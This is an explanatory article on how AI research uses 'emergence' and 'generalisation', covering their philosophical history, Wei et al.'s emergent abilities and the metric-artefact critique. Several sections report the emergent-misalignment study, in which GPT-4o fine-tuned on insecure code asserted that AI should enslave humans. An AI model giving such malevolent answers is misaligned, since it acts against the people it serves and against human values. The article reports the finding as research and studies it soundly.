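# Emergence and generalisation in AI research: what the two terms mean and why one is trusted more than the other

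## What emergence and generalisation mean

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, emergence and generalisation both describe behaviour that goes beyond what a system's developers directly taught it. Emergence, a term from nineteenth-century philosophy, means that a whole does something its parts, or smaller versions of it, do not. Generalisation, which was a term in psychology before AI researchers used it, means that learning from some cases carries over to others. Researchers often apply both terms to the same finding.

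Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malevolent answers to questions unrelated to code, asserting for instance that AI should enslave humans. A later *Nature* article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), uses both terms in one sentence: "We refer to this surprising generalization as emergent misalignment". Misalignment here means conduct at odds with human values. A referee objected in the article's *Peer Review File* that "emergent" seemed to be hype and potentially a misuse of a term from the study of complex systems, but also called the result "an unexpected generalisation effect". Betley and colleagues kept "emergent" and answered, in the article's supplementary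 information, that it has a well-established meaning in research on language models.

### Neural networks and how they learn

A single artificial neuron does very little. It receives signals, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on an output that depends on a threshold (Havlík, 2025, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*). A neural network joins many such neurons in layers. Its parameters are its weights and some other adjustable numbers, and the largest networks have billions or trillions of them.

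The parameters start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to make the network more likely to produce the desired output for a given input. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer that programmers specify only this learning procedure. They don't enter the fact that apples grow on trees or the rule that the verb "bring" needs an object, but trained language models learn both.

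A large language model (LLM) learns mainly by predicting the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct token)

If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, so a lower loss is better. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, and the pre-training loss is the average loss per token.

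Scale means the number of parameters and the amount of training text and computation. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as scale grows, a pattern called a scaling law. Performance on a particular task can improve much less smoothly. Researchers measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

After pre-training, developers can alter a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The flawed code in the opening example was a fine-tuning dataset. In in-context learning, the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. This doesn't change its parameters, so the effect lasts only as long as the prompt does. For example, if a user writes three English words with their French equivalents and then adds a fourth English word, the model supplies the French for it.

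### Emergence from Mill to Chalmers

The idea of emergence is older than the word. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (first published in 1843), Mill distinguished two ways causes act together. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, and anyone who knows the separate laws can work it out in advance. In chemical combination, the effects don't add up this way. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and chemists had to combine the two to find out what they would make. Mill called the new laws that appear in such combinations heteropathic. He still hoped that chemists would one day find the principles by which a compound's properties depend on those of its elements.

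The word comes from *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage in Lewes's *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). A resultant is an effect whose components we can trace, such as a planet's orbit. An emergent is an effect that arises from its components in a form that hides how each of them contributed. Lewes also used water as an example, but he thought a mathematical formula might some day express the hidden process, and "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". On this definition, an effect can stop being emergent when someone works out how its components produce it.

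The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad wanted a notion of emergence that would not lapse in this way. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, contrasted emergent theories with mechanistic ones. In the definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, a whole made of parts A, B and C has emergent properties if nobody could deduce them, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other arrangements. The parts and their arrangement still determine those properties completely, so the same parts arranged in the same way always produce the same properties. Broad's standard example was again the chemical compound, although he accepted that a successful reduction of chemistry to physics would overturn it. He made no such allowance for the experience of colour. He thought that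 even a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the structure of matter could not have predicted what blue looks like.

Beginning in the late 1920s, quantum mechanics explained chemical bonding and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Emergence*, ended claims of emergence in chemistry. Under Lewes's definition, water was therefore emergent until it was explained, whereas under Broad's it never was.

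Mill and Broad also disagreed about what emergence connects. Mill's heteropathic effects come after their causes, while Broad's relation holds at a single moment between a whole and its parts. Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws out this contrast. AI research has a similar split. Some researchers compare a small network with a large one, while others study how the overall behaviour of one finished network relates to its individual weights.

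Physicists revived the idea in the second half of the century. In "More Is Different" (1972), an essay on large collections of particles, Philip Anderson wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". He accepted that the laws of elementary particles hold everywhere, but rejected the belief that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the rest of science from them. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of life, which arises from chemistry and physics but needs research and laws of its own.

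Ten years later the physicist John Hopfield applied this idea to neural networks. In his model each neuron switches on or off according to the weighted signals from the others, and the connections between neurons store patterns. If the network starts from a fragment of one pattern, the neurons keep updating one another until they settle into the complete pattern, much as the atoms in a magnet settle into a common orientation. No single neuron contains the memory. Hopfield called such abilities collective properties of a large number of simple, equivalent components. He did not mean that they were surprising or that they appeared suddenly at a certain size.

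Philosophers produced weaker and stronger versions of the concept. For Mark Bedau, a behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules that govern the parts but can be worked out only by simulation or some equally long step-by-step calculation. In a traffic jam, for example, each driver reacts to the car in front, and the jam drifts backwards along the road even though every driver in it is trying to go forwards. In a line that CSET quotes, Bedau called emergence of this kind "the rule rather than the exception".

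In 2006, David Chalmers drew the distinction between weak and strong emergence that most later writers use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his weak kind with cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell changes according to a simple rule about its neighbours. The patterns that spread across the grid may surprise the person who wrote the rule, but anyone can in principle deduce them from the rule and the starting position. Strong emergence, for which consciousness is the usual candidate, occurs when low-level facts systematically determine a phenomenon but nobody could deduce the truths about it from those facts, even in principle. Connecting the two levels then requires new fundamental laws.

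Strong emergence has little to do with language models. CSET says in a footnote that this definition certainly does not apply to deep learning. The probabilities a model assigns can be calculated from its parameters and the prompt. Havlík writes of the "ontological nature of emergence" in neural networks, but he also grants that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic. He describes the difficulty of predicting its abilities as a practical one, due to complexity, so his argument supports only weak emergence.

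### Generalisation from psychology to machine learning

In experimental psychology, generalisation is the tendency of an animal that has learned a response to one stimulus to give the same response to similar stimuli. For example, a dog that salivates at one tone will also salivate at a slightly higher one. Langley (1986) gave this definition in a footnote to *The Terminology of Machine Learning*, an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*, and remarked that it describes only performance, since the animal's behaviour doesn't have to change over time.

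Langley's main complaint was about his own field, which used "generalisation" in two further senses. In the broader sense, it means any method that produces a rule or description from a set of examples, which every learning system does. In the narrower sense, it means searching from more specific descriptions to more general ones. A program that starts with "small black cat" and drops conditions to reach "cat" generalises in this narrower sense, but one that starts with "animal" and adds conditions does not. Langley suspected that many researchers confused the two senses and so wrongly believed that every method of learning from examples must move from the specific to the general. Both senses had been in use for over a decade. He said he would prefer to abandon the word, and suggested "characterization" for the broader sense.

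The field kept the word, but today it usually means success on cases that were not in the training data, which is closer to the psychologists' meaning than to either of Langley's. Its most exact form is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Suppose a spam filter trains on 1,000 labelled e-mails and still misclassifies 20 of them, a training error of 2%. On 1,000 new e-mails from the same source, it misclassifies 50, a test error of 5%, so the gap is 3 percentage points.

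generalisation gap = error on new cases − error on training cases = 5% − 2% = 3 percentage points

Strictly, the first term is the filter's expected error over every e-mail that the source might produce. Nobody can observe that error, so developers estimate it from a test set kept out of training. A small gap does not prove that a filter is good, since one that misclassifies 30% of the old e-mails and 30% of the new ones has a gap of zero.

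All this assumes that old and new cases come from the same source, which statisticians call a distribution. Out-of-distribution generalisation concerns cases that differ in kind from the training data. If a filter trained on English office e-mail is used on German text messages, its test error of 5% is very little help in predicting how often it will be wrong.

The opening example contains both sorts of test. On coding requests like those in its training data, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues describe the second set as out-of-distribution. "Generalisation" there means that the effects of training carried over. It can hardly mean success, since nobody wanted those answers. In related experiments, they found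 that misaligned answers became more frequent when the format of a question resembled the training data. This is what a psychologist would expect from stimulus generalisation, in which a response weakens as the new stimulus becomes less like the original.

### Senses of emergence in AI research

"Emergent" has at least five uses in writing about language models, and authors slide between them.

| Sense | What the speaker claims | Example |
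|---|---|---|
| By scale | Larger models have an ability that smaller models lack | Picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt |
| Sudden and unpredictable | The ability stays near chance level as models grow, then jumps at a size that nobody could have extrapolated from the smaller ones | Three-digit addition, although some researchers dispute the jump |
| Untrained | The model has an ability for which nobody explicitly trained it | Translating between two languages that never appeared as a pair in the training data |
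| Learned from pre-training data | The model absorbed the ability from text while learning to predict tokens | Knowing that apples grow on trees |
| Effective description | A few large-scale variables predict the system without its microscopic details | Temperature and pressure in a gas; in a language model, a small internal mechanism that predicted its answers to sums without reference to its weights |

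The scale sense has the widest academic use. It goes back to Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), who defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. This definition does not require the ability to appear suddenly or unpredictably, but CSET observes that Wei and colleagues say elsewhere that emergent abilities do both, and that their claims depend on this. A professional basketball player can do things he could not do at the age of five, which satisfies the bare definition, but Wei and colleagues would not call those abilities emergent because he developed them through small improvements.

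To defend the term "emergent misalignment", Betley and colleagues first describe emergent abilities as ones that arise in large models without explicit training. They then quote the definition by scale, which counts an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and restate it "in other words" as abilities that nobody can predict by extrapolating from smaller models. These are three separate claims. A model could gain an untrained ability gradually and predictably, and an ability that developers explicitly trained for could appear only above a certain model size.

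Whether an ability counts as untrained depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly". The explicit task in pre-training is to predict the next token, so on the strict reading every other ability is emergent. CSET says that every ability a neural network attains is emergent in the older, complex-systems meaning of the word. On the looser reading, an ability is untrained if the training text contained no examples of it. To show that translation between two languages qualifies, somebody has to search the text and find no examples of that pair, which is laborious with a modern training set. Berti and colleagues report a related popular usage, in which emergent abilities are in-context learning, or whatever a model develops implicitly during pre-training.

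"Unpredictable" also has two meanings. An online notebook entry, also titled *Emergent Properties*, points out that predicting something can mean foreseeing it or deducing it. When Betley and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had predicted this type of behaviour, they mean that no one foresaw it, which depends on who was looking and what they knew. Their finding is emergent in the way that water was for Lewes, whereas Broad would have asked whether anyone could have deduced it.

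No benchmark score can establish the last sense in the table. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025), who write from the perspective of complexity science, ask for evidence of a simpler description inside the model that predicts its behaviour and makes the individual weights irrelevant. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard. They add that an abrupt rise on a performance curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense, and that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested against the stricter standard.

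### Two different questions

Emergence relates different levels or sizes of a system, such as neurons to the network or a small model to a large one. Generalisation relates training to new cases. One behaviour can therefore be an instance of both, and often is. Havlík describes a network that learns to recognise cats from many pictures and then recognises cats it has never seen, which is generalisation. He also calls this ability emergent, because it belongs to the network as a whole rather than to any single neuron or layer. The malevolent answers of the fine-tuned GPT-4o are a second case. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as a phenomenon in which models "generalize" from narrow fine-tuning to broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models and strongest in the most capable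 one they tested.

Either can also occur without the other. A straight line fitted to the prices and floor areas of a hundred houses may predict the price of the next house quite well. This is generalisation without emergence, since the line has only two parameters and the role of each is clear. If a large language model can recite a long document from its training data and smaller models with the same training cannot, the ability has emerged with scale, but the model has not generalised, because the document was in its training data. A lookup table that returns stored answers to stored questions shows neither emergence nor generalisation.

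The two terms are not completely separate, because Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell count generalisation across qualitatively different tasks among their possible signs of emergence. In the other senses of emergence they are separate, and claims about them need different evidence. Showing that a model has generalised requires knowing what was in the training data and testing the model on something else, whereas showing that an ability emerged by scale requires testing a series of models of different sizes in the same way. Betley and colleagues got evidence of generalisation just by asking the fine-tuned GPT-4o the unrelated questions, but for evidence of emergence by scale they had to repeat the experiment on weaker and stronger models.

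## The view that large models gain emergent abilities

The claim that language models gain emergent abilities took its present form in 2022, and its evidence came from models that developers have long since replaced. That January, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was writing a blog series called *More Is Different for AI*, after Anderson's essay. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he used "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by an increase in scale, and "phase transition" for cases in which the change is sharp. His examples included uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction only in a large, dense mass, and the specialisation of labour, which develops more gradually. Steinhardt counted both as emergence, so on his definition an ability can emerge slowly. In a later post, *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022),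 he added that nobody explicitly designed or intended the new capabilities.

Steinhardt's examples start well before language models. Warren Weaver suggested a statistical approach to machine translation in 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. Steinhardt attributed the delay to the cost of storage. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, and IBM's model learned from 2.87 million sentences. A more recent example is few-shot prompting, which relies on in-context learning. GPT-3's few-shot translation score rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. He also included grokking, a finding about generalisation, as an example of emergence. In grokking, a network fits its training data early and succeeds on unseen cases only much later.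 On some small mathematical datasets, networks answered every training example correctly after 1,000 steps but almost no new ones until about step 100,000, when their accuracy on new examples suddenly began to climb.

He used these cases to argue against forecasting AI by extrapolation alone. He dated four shifts, to about 1995 (storage), 2015 (computing power), 2020 (few-shot prompting) and 2021 (grokking), and concluded that trends were breaking more and more often. In a footnote he conceded that the list probably had selection bias and recency effects. This is a serious weakness because four cases picked by one author can't establish a rate. The first two shifts also changed which methods were practical for researchers, while the last two concern what a trained network could do.

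### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a paradox in the models of the time: developers could use scaling laws to predict a model's loss, but not which particular tasks it would be able to do. The researchers compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day.

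The two patterns can coexist because any one task makes up a tiny part of the text on which developers measure loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.8. The loss on those tokens falls from 6.91 to 0.22, but the average loss hardly moves:

change in average loss = (6.91 − 0.22) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.00007

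Three-digit addition is also the most familiar real example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues plotted its arithmetic results as a curve. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion model got 8% right and the 175-billion model 80%. Anyone extrapolating from the models below 6 billion parameters would have expected the largest model to fail.

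There was no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 72 percentage points somewhere within that thirteenfold increase in size, and the results cannot show whether it rose in one step or steadily.

DeepMind's language model Gopher gave a similar result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a third example from Ganguli and colleagues, Google models wrote working programs for a given problem 6% of the time at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion. This gain is much smaller, but it came from only a doubling in size, after the previous hundredfold increase had brought very little improvement.

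*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a small experiment that illustrates what a qualitative change might look like. Researchers asked GPT-3 models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger models gave George Washington the most probability for both questions, apparently identifying the answer as a president but not distinguishing "first" from "second". Only still larger models got both right. The loss on the correct answer, however, improved smoothly with size.

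### The 2022 definition and its plots

Wei, Tay and colleagues defined emergence by scale in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (June 2022). They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, because scores stay near random up to some critical scale and then rise well above random. The definition is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version in which the ability appears suddenly, then notes that other researchers dispute the suddenness.

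Wei and colleagues collected published results from five families of language models (GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM) and plotted them task by task. They trained no models for the paper. Each point on a plot is one model. Its height is the model's score on the task, and its horizontal position is the computation used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so moving the same distance to the right always multiplies the computation by the same factor. A reader looks for a run of points at chance level followed by points clearly above it. Chance is 25% for a question with four options and about zero for a sum, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

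Wei and colleagues also drew the plots with parameters on the horizontal axis, and the curves looked much the same. Every GPT-3 model, for instance, trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so computation grew in proportion to size. The choice of axis can still matter when models train on different amounts of text. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on over four times as much text and used about the same computation. Both models scored far above chance on MMLU, reaching that level with similar computation despite their very different sizes. Wei and colleagues concluded that emergence is best seen as a function of many correlated variables.

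They did not think the thresholds were permanent either. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, possibly because of better training data. Models have improved much further since then. Berti and colleagues cite a score of 96.4% on grade-school mathematics problems for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is itself no longer a recent model. The 2022 figures record when certain models first managed certain tasks, and they do not show how large a model needs to be today.

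Wei and colleagues wrote that it was largely unexplained why an ability should need a minimum scale. They suggested that a problem with a certain number of sequential steps may require a network with about that many layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) later argued this for one retrieval task. They also suggested that answering factual questions requires enough parameters to store the facts. Finally, they considered whether scoring without partial credit made gradual progress look sudden, and judged this an incomplete explanation.

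### Breakthrough tasks and the list of 137

Many of the plotted tasks came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests that researchers from many institutions contributed. As Berti and colleagues recount, its creators had already proposed two measures of how scores change with model size. "Linearity" measured steady improvement, and "breakthroughness" measured a jump at some scale. Tasks with high breakthroughness included detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a form of modified arithmetic. The creators noted that the jumps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit.

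Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand. An appendix to their paper lists them by name:

| How scores changed with scale | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent: near chance, then well above it | 67 | Modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, understanding fables |
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | Simple arithmetic, unit conversion, general knowledge |
| Flat: no model beat chance | 45 | Sudoku, checkmate in one move |
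| None of these, for example because results were too noisy | 40 | Spelling bee, boolean expressions |

About a third of the tasks were therefore emergent, and nearly as many improved smoothly. No kind of task clearly dominated the emergent group. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share, which surprised Wei and colleagues because some of the earliest examples were arithmetical. They also admitted that "near-random" is open to interpretation, so two of them had to agree on every task they labelled emergent. Their labels don't always match the BIG-bench measure. For example, they put identifying chemical elements in the smooth group, while the creators of BIG-bench counted it as a breakthrough task.

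The longer list that people often quote comes from a blog post, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, in which Wei added 51 MMLU subjects, 7 individual tasks and 12 prompting strategies to the 67 BIG-bench tasks. The total makes the evidence look broader than it is, because almost a third of the list comes from a single comparison between two models. Forty-four of the MMLU entries are subjects in which Chinchilla first succeeded at 70 billion parameters, and the next smaller Chinchilla model had 7 billion.

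In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Small models get worse results this way than by answering directly, while large models get much better ones. Wei's explanation is that producing a long chain of reasoning confuses small models. This reversal with scale is easier to call a qualitative change than a higher score on the same test is.

### Why its holders keep the word

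In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives four reasons for thinking emergent abilities are important. The first is that they are hard to predict. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but Wei says other behaviours are unpredictable even from a model trained with half the computation, so a developer who knows what loss the next model will reach still doesn't know what it will be able to do.

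His second reason is that nobody specified these abilities, since the developers trained the model only to predict the next word.

Wei also argues that nobody knows the full range of abilities that have emerged, since nobody has tested every possible task. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a press report of a talk by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei recalled that OpenAI found unanticipated abilities in GPT-3 during training, such as speaking Italian and writing Python, but learned only from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript. This is good evidence that developers can overlook an ability, but it isn't evidence of a threshold, because an untested ability may have grown gradually.

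Wei expects further scaling to bring more emergent abilities. His best precedent is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and recommended a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without that change. On this view, a model's failure at one size is weak evidence that a larger one will fail too. Wei and colleagues therefore called the BIG-bench tasks on which performance had stayed flat candidates for future emergence, though they allowed that some abilities may never emerge.

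The term "generalisation" describes only part of these results, because it omits their dependence on scale. Wei's list describes fine-tuning on written instructions as enabling "zero-shot generalization to unseen tasks", meaning tasks for which the prompt contains no solved examples. The list includes it because this generalisation depended on scale. In the original experiments, fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got a similar effect in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, so the threshold did not hold for all models.

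### Safety and policy

Safety researchers took up the idea because a dangerous ability might appear the way addition did. CSET gives the example of a model that, at a certain scale, suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. If the ability had grown predictably, developers and governments would have had time to prepare. Wei and colleagues list inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might exist only in future models.

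Ganguli and colleagues add an argument about incentives. Predictable loss makes a larger model a safer investment, because a company can calculate what a given improvement will cost, so the company has a reason to build the model before anyone knows what it will do. Its abilities remain uncertain even after release, because users can give it inputs that its developers never tried. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

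Testing a finished model is slow. CSET notes that almost a year passed after GPT-4's release before researchers had designed and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. It did not seem to help. The argument about emergence has reached the United States Congress, where the House Science Committee wrote that later research had "debunked" the paper by Wei and colleagues.

This case for caution holds even without sudden jumps, because gradual improvement can still surprise people if nobody measures it. A sudden jump leaves time to prepare if someone can forecast it. For safety, the important question is how well people can predict these changes, and their record is mixed. Steinhardt has run forecasting competitions on AI benchmarks. According to CSET, the 2021 forecasts greatly underestimated what models would achieve by 2022, but the 2022 forecasts for the following year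 were much more accurate. Wei and colleagues wrote that the risks are important whether or not they fit the definition of emergence.

### Discovered, not designed

CSET makes the broader claim that every ability a neural network attains is emergent, whether or not it appears at a threshold. These abilities are, in a phrase that CSET quotes, "discovered, not designed". Engineers, by contrast, design a car part by part, so somebody can explain how each part contributes to the whole, and a mechanic can replace one that fails. Most software is modular in the same way, and computer scientists usually associate emergence with bugs.

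Developers do not design a model's abilities individually, which is why they have to test a model to find out what it can do. But "not designed" is too broad a definition of emergence to distinguish one ability from another. It makes the 58 BIG-bench tasks that improved smoothly just as emergent as the 67 that did not. Even a straight line fitted to house prices qualifies, because its slope came from the data. Adding that the behaviour must be hard to work out from the parts would exclude the line, but it would still admit everything a large language model learns, so calling GPT-3's addition emergent would only mean that GPT-3 learned it. CSET comes close to accepting this point when it remarks that emergence is so common that the term often has limited usefulness. The narrower claim by Wei and colleagues does exclude some abilities, and better measurements could show that it is wrong about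 any of the 67 tasks.

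## The view that emergent abilities are a measurement artefact

Much of GPT-3's jump in arithmetic may come from how researchers scored its answers. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the researcher's choice of metric creates the jump, because a model can get steadily better at producing each token of an answer while its score stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

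The BIG-bench paper and Wei and colleagues had already discussed this explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues turned it into a formula and tested the formula's predictions. They dispute the claim that abilities appear sharply and unpredictably as models grow. They don't address other uses of "emergent", such as for abilities that nobody trained the model to have.

### From smooth loss to steep scores

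The derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

Schaeffer and colleagues use this form only as an illustration. Their argument needs the loss to fall smoothly, whatever the exact curve. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, p follows directly from it:

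p = e^(−loss)

As the loss falls smoothly towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long. Exact match, an all-or-nothing metric, gives a point only if every token is right. If the model's success on each token is independent of its success on the others, the probability of a point is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance gives partial credit. It counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving additions and deletions aside, its expected value is the number of wrong tokens:

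expected wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The two metrics give very different pictures of the same progress. For an answer of ten tokens, the figures are:

| Probability of a correct token (p) | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model removes three of its five errors, but exact match gains only 11 percentage points. The next rise, to 0.95, removes only 1.5 errors but adds 49 points. A researcher who looked only at exact match would see a breakthrough in the second rise and miss the larger improvement before it.

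The curve of p^10 is steep but has no break, and anyone who knew p for the smaller models could have predicted the rise. Longer answers make the curve steeper. In an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda pointed out that even a one-token answer gives a curve with a steep part, because p is itself an exponential function of the loss.

Small test sets make the effect worse. At a per-token accuracy of p = 0.5, a model gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand exactly right. On a test of 100 questions it has a 91% chance of getting none right, so the researcher records a zero and concludes that the ability is absent. Testing few large models also contributes, because a steep curve with only one or two points on its upper half looks like a step.

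Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the model only has to choose an option. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has two options and a larger model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55. The score goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better). A whole test shows a jump only if many questions cross the halfway mark at about the same model size.

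### Two assumptions behind the formula

The formula for exact match treats tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this is not true, but defend the approximation because, they say, its curves resemble the published ones. In an appendix, they take one step that they call "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry" and assume that every token has the same chance of being wrong, which they say is empirically false.

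If independence fails, the expected number of wrong tokens is still L(1 − p), but exact match can change a great deal. Suppose that a model finds half the questions easy and half of them hard. It gets each token right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.61 on the hard ones. The average p is 0.8 and the model makes two errors per answer on average, as in the table. Exact match is 46%, however, where the formula gives 11%:

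(0.99^10 + 0.61^10) ÷ 2 ≈ (0.904 + 0.007) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.46

In the extreme case, the model gets either the whole answer right or every token wrong, and exact match equals p, which is 80%. When errors cluster like this, all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates progress much less than the formula implies. Exact match could rise from 11% to 80% with no change in p if errors once spread across all the answers became concentrated in a few. The average edit distance would stay the same, although the model would be far more useful. A smooth curve under partial credit therefore doesn't rule out an abrupt change.

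The argument also assumes that the loss on the task falls smoothly. This has to be tested by experiment for each task, because scaling laws describe the average loss, which would hardly change if the loss on three-digit sums dropped abruptly.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. These were the sizes that outsiders could query through OpenAI's interface in March 2023. Each prompt contained two solved examples followed by an unsolved problem, either multiplying two two-digit numbers or adding two four-digit numbers.

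Under exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance made the improvement look gradual. Because the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves can only come from the scoring.

They also generated more test questions to measure very low scores. Even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts, so the independence assumption seems to have caused little error for these two tasks.

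Berti and colleagues see irregularities in the edit-distance curves where Schaeffer and colleagues see smooth progress. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues give no error bounds or statistical tests for the claimed match between formula and data. The disagreement is hard to settle with only four models, the largest of which is 26 times the size of the next largest.

Critics also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has one wrong digit and gets nearly full credit, although it is out by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to test mathematical skill, but it is a weaker objection to the argument about metrics, which only requires that two ways of scoring the same answers produce curves of different shapes.

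Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the larger test's accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues also object that going from below 10% to nearly 100% is still a significant jump. They are right about the size of the gain, and the axis does make it look smaller. But the graph also shows that the small models' scores were above zero and rising, which could not be seen in the original plots.

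### Which metrics show jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query other models because the developers had not given outsiders access, so they used published BIG-bench results for those models. They reasoned that emergence should appear under all reasonable metrics if it was a property of the models, but mainly under a few if it came from the scoring.

They looked for jumps with a formula from the BIG-bench project called the emergence score. It takes the models in order of size and compares the total range of their scores with a typical step from one model to the next:

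emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

The result is negative if the best-scoring model is smaller than the worst-scoring one. At most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench tasks use as their preferred measure showed possible emergence by this test.

Berti and colleagues consider the test too strict. They report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, and suggest that anything from 20 to 100 might reasonably count as well. As an example they take four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%:

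1. The steps between models are 5, 10 and 70 percentage points.
2. The squares of the steps are 25, 100 and 4,900, and their median is 100.
3. The square root of 100 is 10, and the range is 90 − 5 = 85.
4. The emergence score is 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5.

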